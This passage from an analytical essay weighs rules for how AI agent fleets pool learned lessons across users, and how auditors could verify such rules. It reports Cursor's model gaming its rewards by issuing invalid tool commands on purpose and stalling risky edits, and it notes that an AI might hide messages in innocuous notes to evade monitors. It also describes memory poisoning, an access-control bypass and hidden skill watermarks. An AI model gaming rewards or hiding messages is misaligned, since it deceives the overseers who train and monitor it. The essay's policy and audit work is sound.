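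The terms at other companies are broadly similar. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on consumers' chats and coding sessions if they allow it, but leaves out incognito chats. Google says it also uses data from its Gemini apps for its generative AI models. Since April 2026, GitHub has trained on individual Copilot users' sessions unless they opt out. It leaves out business and enterprise customers, as OpenAI does by default. Retraining therefore pools data mainly from consumers' assistants.

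The delay in pooled learning may not matter much. In an online debate about continual learning, one participant imagined a million instances of a model each gathering a week of experience, or about 19,000 years in total. The company would then use this experience to train the next model a month later. The participant doubted that each instance's inability to learn for itself would hold the company back much.

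Another participant replied that a model trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes, make more as a result, and eventually get worse. That danger should be smaller when something outside the model has checked the conclusions. Users' sessions contain many such checks, because people run the code they receive and complain when it fails.

Cursor updates its coding model as often as every five hours, so the delay can be shorter than with SkillClaw's nightly updates to a text library. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a live comparison, the share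 of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The process also produced some of the faults that people fear from pooled memory. Cursor at first discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands deliberately when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues corrected both problems by changing the rewards.

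When consumers allow training on their data, Anthropic keeps it for up to five years, so a lesson from one session could affect models the company has not yet designed.

A drafter could close this gap by applying the noninterference test to weights as well as stored text. But the rule would then restrict any model trained on other people's sessions, which is ordinary practice at most large AI companies. A drafter who accepts ordinary releases and objects only to continuous pooling has to distinguish them by what happens between the session and the release. Cursor tests each version, so the rule would have to specify how thorough the testing must be and whether a person must take part. That would make it a rule about review, which would apply just as well to a text library.

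### Harmless sharing that the rule forbids

A shared list of broken links fails the noninterference test, because an entry from A's session changes which pages B's agent tries to open. Yet the list adds little to what a fleet can do, and without it every user's agents must find the same dead pages separately. Changes to software create similar repeated work. Gao and colleagues examined 256 skills that developers had written for their own projects and later edited. About a quarter had needed changes because something had been renamed or one tool had replaced another.

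One remedy is to exempt facts about outside systems, but the exemption could easily become too broad. Exempting all facts would let through much of what makes shared skills useful, such as the file locations and formats that helped most in SkillClaw's smaller test. Some factual entries are also dangerous. Falsely listing a page as dead only makes agents skip a working page, but if the list also gives replacement addresses, an attacker could send every user's agents to a malicious site.

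A narrow exemption would avoid most of this. Each entry could have fixed fields for an address, a status and the date of the last check, with no space for instructions. The provider's software could retest every link before sharing it. A list of changed interfaces would also need the old and new names, which the software could compare with the official documentation.

Families and tiny firms are easier cases. If two people each give an assistant 100 tasks a month, pooling gives it only 200 tasks to learn from, which in the invented example raises coverage after one month from 16% to 22%. A lesson the assistant learns from one person can spoil the other's result, but the two can talk about it. They may want some privacy from each other, which a setting for private notes can provide. A rule could treat a small group as one user if its members have agreed to share.

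The group needs a maximum size, or a provider could enrol a million strangers as one household. Lessons must also stay in the group where they began. If everyone belonged to two groups of ten, with no other overlap between groups, a lesson that assistants carried from group to group could reach almost six million people after six transfers.

### What the number of users stands in for

Better definitions can fix the cases of families, broken links and marketplaces while keeping the basic idea of a per-user rule. They can also fix the case of the public web, except for stores that nobody knows about. In the other four cases, every repair replaces the number of users with a different criterion. For the AI company it is the kind of work, for the large customer and the busy user it is the volume of experience, and for retraining it is the quality of review.

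The number of users is a reasonably good measure of how much experience a memory store collects when each person has one assistant and uses it about as much as everyone else. It becomes a worse measure as single customers can run more agents.

A per-user rule is much easier to defend as a way to contain errors than as a limit on self-improvement. The number of people whose assistants load a bad lesson directly measures how far it can spread, but not how much the assistants improve. An AI company's research agents could improve quickly through a store that serves one person, while a hundred million people's assistants could share a list of dead links and learn almost nothing from it.

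## Rules between a ban and free pooling, and how to check them

A drafter can limit pooling without banning it or relying only on the number of users. The table compares six designs by applying each to the same lesson. Suppose a provider has a million users. On Monday, a bookkeeper's agent discovers that, since a recent update, an accounting program omits the last page of invoices from an export unless the agent closes the preview window first. The numbers in the rules are only examples.

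| Design | The rule in a sentence | What happens to Monday's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on automatic transfer | What one user's instances store may not change how another user's instances behave unless the other user chooses to install it. | It stays in the bookkeeper's store. Other people get it only if the bookkeeper publishes it and they install it. |
| Approved releases | Lessons may reach other users only in a numbered version of the library that a named person has approved after testing. | A reviewer reads it on Wednesday, and everyone gets it in the next release, perhaps the following Monday. |
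| Fixed delay | No lesson may reach other users until 14 days after an instance stored it. | Everyone gets it two weeks later, by which time the accounting company may have fixed the fault. |
| Separate pools | A provider may pool lessons only within groups of at most 10,000 users, with no transfer between groups. | Up to 9,999 other users get it on Tuesday. Agents in the other groups have to find it for themselves. |
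| Content limit | Instances may share facts about outside tools across users, but not methods for developing AI systems. | Everyone gets it on Tuesday, because it concerns an accounting program. |
| Test trigger | If shared learning raises a named capability score by more than five points, sharing stops until the provider has fully evaluated the system again. | Everyone gets it on Tuesday, because it barely affects the score. |

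### What each rule stops and what it costs

A ban on automatic transfer is technically easy to enforce. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments with synthetic users in which a search of a pooled store returned other users' entries. Separating the stores prevented this, as did filtering entries by owner or checking each result's owner before the agent used it. The ban stops errors and bad habits from spreading automatically through the store, but still lets users share lessons deliberately.

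The main drawback of confining memory to each user is that agents learn less. In *Who Remembers What?*, five synthetic users worked with seven agents. Memory confined to each user raised the pass rate by 8.8 percentage points over no memory, while the best version of a system that also shared lessons raised it by 16.3. The difference probably overstates what ordinary users would lose, because the experiment gave the same tasks to several users.

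Under approved releases, the provider treats the library like any other software. It collects candidate lessons, merges duplicates, has a person read the changes, tests the exact library that users will get, and keeps the previous version. This process prevents untested edits from reaching everyone overnight. But it does not limit how much the fleet learns, because reviewers may approve every useful lesson.

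The expense is mostly staff time. If a fleet does 100 million tasks a month and one task in 1,000 produces a lesson that is still new after merging duplicates, reviewers have 100,000 lessons to read each month. At five minutes each, that takes about 8,300 hours a month, or 52 full-time reviewers. A large provider could easily afford them, but at that speed they would miss some faults, especially in skills that contain code.

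A fixed delay needs no judgement about individual lessons. Unlike Amodei's proposed wait, it also works for a library that changes daily, because each lesson has its own waiting period. The delay mainly slows compounding. A library that updates every night can improve 365 times a year, with each round building on the last. With a 14-day wait, a round takes 15 days, so there are about 24 a year. If every round made the fleet 1% better, after a year it would be about 1.27 times as good as at the start, instead of about 38 times. The real reduction would be smaller, because the fleet collects more experience in a longer round and so probably improves more.

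The wait also gives faults time to appear in the account where the lesson began. If the lesson fails one time in ten and the bookkeeper's agent uses it ten times during the wait, there is a 65% chance of at least one failure. The wait only helps if somebody notices the failure and reports it. Corrections and deletions would need an exemption, or the provider would have to leave a known bad lesson in place for two weeks.

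Separate pools build on the separate memory banks that Mallen of Redwood Research suggested. Mallen also suggests running some instances with no memory and wiping the memory periodically. If each pool is capped at 10,000 users, one bad entry can affect at most 1% of the provider's million users. The provider can also compare pools. If it assigns users to pools at random and agents in one pool start deleting files twice as often as agents in the others, it would know to check that pool's library first.

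The drawback is narrower experience. In the earlier invented example comparing pool sizes, coverage after a month would fall from 91% to 66%. Agents would also repeat many discoveries, up to 100 times each, and agents in several pools could independently learn the same bad lesson.

Very small pools may not be safer for the people in them. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studied how a bias in the evaluator that scores agents' work passes to later agents through stored records. The bias spread when 20% of the records were contaminated, and the experiments found no safe level, although newer models resisted the bias. Reaching 20% would take 2,000 bad contributors in a pool of 10,000 but only one in a pool of five.

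A content limit restricts what the fleet gets better at, so it addresses the worry about self-improvement more directly than a cap on users does. The bookkeeper would lose nothing under it. However, a wrong fact about the accounting program would spread as quickly as a right one, and someone or something has to sort the lessons. *Who Remembers What?* describes a system that splits each session into a shareable part and a protected part, which go to separate writers, so the model that writes shared lessons never sees the protected material. At most 0.02% of probes found a planted private fact where other users could read it, but between 0.9% and 4.8%, depending on the version, found one user's document preferences in another user's memory.

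A filter for AI research methods would probably make more mistakes than one for private facts, because research methods have no recognisable form, as a bank account number does. The boundary between AI research and other knowledge is also unclear. For example, an agent might learn that a popular program for training neural networks crashes with a certain setting. That is a fact about an outside tool, but it also helps AI research.

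For a test trigger, the provider keeps the model's weights fixed and runs the same test with the current library and with the one in use at the last full evaluation. If the provider compared the current library only with last week's, the fleet could gain four points every week without ever crossing a five-point margin.

The test also has to be large. Suppose two libraries are equally good and agents succeed on half the tasks with either. If each run has 400 tasks, the newer library will appear more than five points better about 8% of the time by chance. With 2,500 tasks per run, this happens about 0.02% of the time. In SkillClaw's trial, retesting an unchanged library moved a score by eight points, so the test would have produced false alarms there.

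A test trigger can apply to any memory store, however few people share it, so it could cover an AI company's research agents or a single customer with thousands of agents. It misses abilities that nobody tests and harmful lessons that don't change the score. It also requires testing, and everyone stops receiving new lessons, even useful ones, while the provider carries out the full evaluation.

A regulator could combine these rules. Approved releases and a test trigger work well together because both require testing a fixed version of the library, the first for errors and the second for improvement. A 14-day delay adds little to a release process that already takes a week. Separate pools are harder to combine with human review, since 100 libraries need far more checking than one.

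### Version control for lessons

Programmers use version control to save every change to their code as a commit, which includes the author, the time and the exact text that changed. The team can go back to any earlier version. FedSkillGit, which Lan and colleagues presented in October 2026, applies this method to a single skill document that many users' agents share. In its main experiments, three of ten clients proposed changes in each round.

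The bookkeeper's agent does its tasks with the current document. A second model, the optimiser, reads the records of those tasks and proposes a limited number of edits. Each edit must add a rule at a named place or replace a named rule, and must cite evidence from the records. For Monday's lesson, the optimiser would add a rule to close the preview before exporting invoices. The client would then package the edit with a short summary of what went wrong to form the commit.

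Before the commit leaves the client, one model replaces names, file paths and other identifying details with placeholders, and another checks the result against a fixed list of the client's private values. In the experiments, 81% of commits passed this check on the first attempt, compared with 33% without the placeholder step.

On the server, a merge agent labels each edit as kept, duplicate, promoted to a shared rule, or rejected. It has instructions not to rewrite the clients' text, which makes it easier to trace an accepted rule to its commit. All the clients then score the new document on their own test tasks and send back only their success rates. The server publishes the document if its combined score at least matches the current version's, and otherwise keeps the current version. The process stops after two rejected documents in a row.

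Across nine combinations of model and task, clients that shared a document scored 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points higher than clients that each improved their own copy, with an average gain of 4.3 points. The advertised improvement of "up to 22%" is relative, and compares a score of 40.0% with the 32.8% achieved by another sharing method. The clients were all working on the same kind of problem, which favours pooling.

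A history like this would help an inspector check most of the six rules. Commit and release times show whether the provider kept to a required delay. The contributor list shows whether a pool exceeded its cap, and the changed text shows whether anyone shared a forbidden kind of lesson. The history could also record who approved each release, but FedSkillGit has no approval step. Its test measures only success on tasks, so a cheat that scored well would pass. Lan and colleagues expect tasks without automatic scoring would probably need a person.

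FedSkillGit also keeps a document of earlier failures and rejected edits, which the optimisers and the merge agent read but the working agents never load. When the researchers withheld it from the optimisers, one score fell from 78.6% to 76.9%, so it evidently carries useful lessons between clients. An inspector who read only the published skill would miss this document.

The privacy protections also limit inspection, because the full session records stay with the clients. An inspector can see which client proposed a rule but cannot confirm what happened in the session that led to it. A provider could also share lessons by another route and leave them out of the history.

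### Planting a marker

An auditor can test a product without relying on the provider's records. The auditor opens two accounts, teaches the assistant in one something that nobody else knows, and looks for signs of it in the other. This is a practical version of the noninterference test. *Who Remembers What?* similarly hid invented personal facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, and then searched for them in other users' memory.

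An invented fact is a poor marker for a skill library, however, because a library that keeps only lessons that improve results may discard it. A useful fact would work better. The auditor could set up a small web service that rejects any request without an undocumented code, chosen at random from 1,000 possibilities. The agent in the first account finds the code by trial and error. If the agent in the second account then uses the right code on its first attempt, that would suggest the lesson was shared, because a guess would be right only one time in 1,000.

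Finding a planted marker in another account is strong evidence of a transfer, but finding none is much weaker evidence that nothing crossed. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding a leak from the harder task of certifying that there is none, and uses planted secrets to measure what a limited number of queries misses. If one lesson in 1,000 crosses between accounts, an auditor who plants 100 markers has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them cross.

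The auditor may also miss a marker that is present. *ContextLeak* (2025) tested whether models would reveal planted text in their context, and found that accuracy depended on how the auditor phrased the question and on the kind of marker. Sometimes the agent never picks up the marker. In *Who Remembers What?*, agents opened a planted file in 6% to 26% of attempts, depending on the memory system.

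The design of the pool also affects the audit. If a provider shares a lesson only after 300 users have found it, a marker in one account will never spread, so the auditor needs to put it in at least 300 accounts. If the provider shares lessons after a delay, the auditor has to wait at least that long.

A memory service may enforce its access rules on one retrieval method but not on another. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial memory service called MemClaw in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. MemClaw kept different customers' memories separate, but within one customer's memory, an agent could fetch an entry outside its permitted scope by requesting it by identifier. An auditor who tested only the search function might have missed this fault, which the operator fixed during the study.

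### Tracing a lesson to its source

An inspector with access to the provider's systems can look for routes that a marker test would miss. The inspector would list every store that instances can write to, every process that reads those stores, and every place the results go, including summaries, standing instructions, evaluators and training data.

Wu and colleagues did something similar for test environments that were supposed to keep agents' attempts separate. They ran probes to see whether information could cross between attempts, and read the source code to find other possible routes. One scoring system gave each attempt its own results file but let attempts overwrite files in a shared workspace. Another environment gave agents separate browser sessions that used the same accounts. This kind of inspection shows where lessons could travel, but not necessarily whether they did, and it misses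 any system the provider does not disclose.

Records of origin can fill part of this gap. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls such records underdeveloped for agent memory. It recommends that each entry carry a record of its source, when it was written, how it was later changed and how agents have used it. This is feasible when the software keeps the records automatically. Margalit and colleagues tested 50 chains in MemClaw in which one entry led to another over four steps. They reconstructed every chain and identified the right writer each time.

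The most serious problem is rewording. Suppose that on Tuesday a model combines the bookkeeper's lesson with five others and writes "close open windows before any file operation". By Friday another model has turned this into general advice about preparing a program before using it, and the provider puts that advice in every assistant's instructions. Nothing in the text now links it to the bookkeeper, or even to accounting. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* that rewriting can erase a memory's source from its text, while labels that the platform keeps outside the text survive. But this works only if every process that rewrites a lesson passes the labels on. If an employee reads the lesson and writes similar advice a month later, there is no record of where the advice came from.

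Finding the same lesson in two accounts does not prove a transfer either. The accounting program changed for everyone on the same day, so hundreds of agents may have worked out the answer independently.

Hidden marks can survive some rewording. *SkillCODER* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add instructions to a skill that make an agent give a distinctive reply to a secret query. The method correctly identified the skill's owner 99.2% of the time. Accuracy stayed at 96% or higher on open models after attackers paraphrased, shortened or rearranged the text, and at 86.4% or higher against attackers who knew the method or combined several buyers' copies.

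A regulator could use such marks to track complete skills, but a one-sentence lesson has little room for a mark. The marks reduced the skills' usefulness on open models by an average of 9.8 points out of 100. The method also raises a safety objection because it hides instructions in text that reviewers need to understand.

None of these checks works well for models that people run without a provider. A group can download a model, run it on their own computers and exchange skill files or commits privately, so there is no company whose systems an inspector could examine. Public registries are easier to inspect but often keep poor records. According to Huang and colleagues, nearly 7,000 of the 47,094 skills on ClawHub, the largest open registry, were exact copies republished by other people, and the registry does not track which skill came from which. So in practice, all six rules would mainly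 bind companies that run models for the public. Those companies probably have the largest pools of experience, but a small group of skilled researchers might not need a large pool.

### Memory that people can read, edit and reverse

Some researchers who study continual learning recommend that people be able to read and edit what a system has learned and undo any update, no matter who shares the memory. They would like future systems to resemble today's coding assistants, which keep notes in ordinary language, take a visible action to save each one, and reason about the notes in words when using them. They also see a reason to establish such designs early. Once developers have built tools around readable notes, they would switch to an unreadable form of memory only if it worked much better.

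Mallen also favours keeping memory in text but doubts that this will be enough, because unreadable memory may perform better and an AI may find it easy to hide a message in innocent-looking text. He suggests that the company could also ask the AI to look for suspicious notes while it is still mostly well behaved, and watch for entries that instances refer to unusually often. It could monitor the AI with a copy that has no access to the shared memory, although this might cost more to run. Repeating the pre-release safety tests throughout deployment would help too, though the staff who run them may be busy with the next model.

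Reversal is the least developed of the three properties. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any form of it. Those 27 include works that restore an earlier memory, undo a half-finished task, or repair effects in the outside world, and the last kind is the rarest.

If the provider discovers on Friday that a lesson added on Monday has damaged some invoices, it can restore last week's library in minutes. It will need longer to find other lessons based on the bad one, and it cannot recall invoices that customers have already received. Restoring an earlier state can cause new harm, because an agent that restarts from that state may repeat a payment. Ding and colleagues also describe a conflict between auditing and privacy, since a tamper-proof log of every change makes it hard to honour a user's request to delete personal data.

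Whether these properties would make a limit on pooling unnecessary depends on what the limit is for. There is a good case that they would if its purpose is to contain errors. One shared library is already easier to check than a million private stores, and if the provider can also trace and withdraw any lesson within an hour, a limit on pooling would add a burden but little safety. But somebody has to read and test the lessons, so this argument supports approved releases more than free pooling.

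The opposite answer also has good support. People can reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and the confident wrong answers in the hospital tests and the harmless-looking summaries of hostile discussions show how easily they could miss one. Also, none of the three properties limits how capable a fleet becomes. A library of excellent methods for AI research could be readable and easy to undo, and its owner would have strong commercial reasons to keep it. Someone who wants to slow self-improvement would therefore still want a limit, although a content limit or a test trigger would work better than a cap on the number of users.
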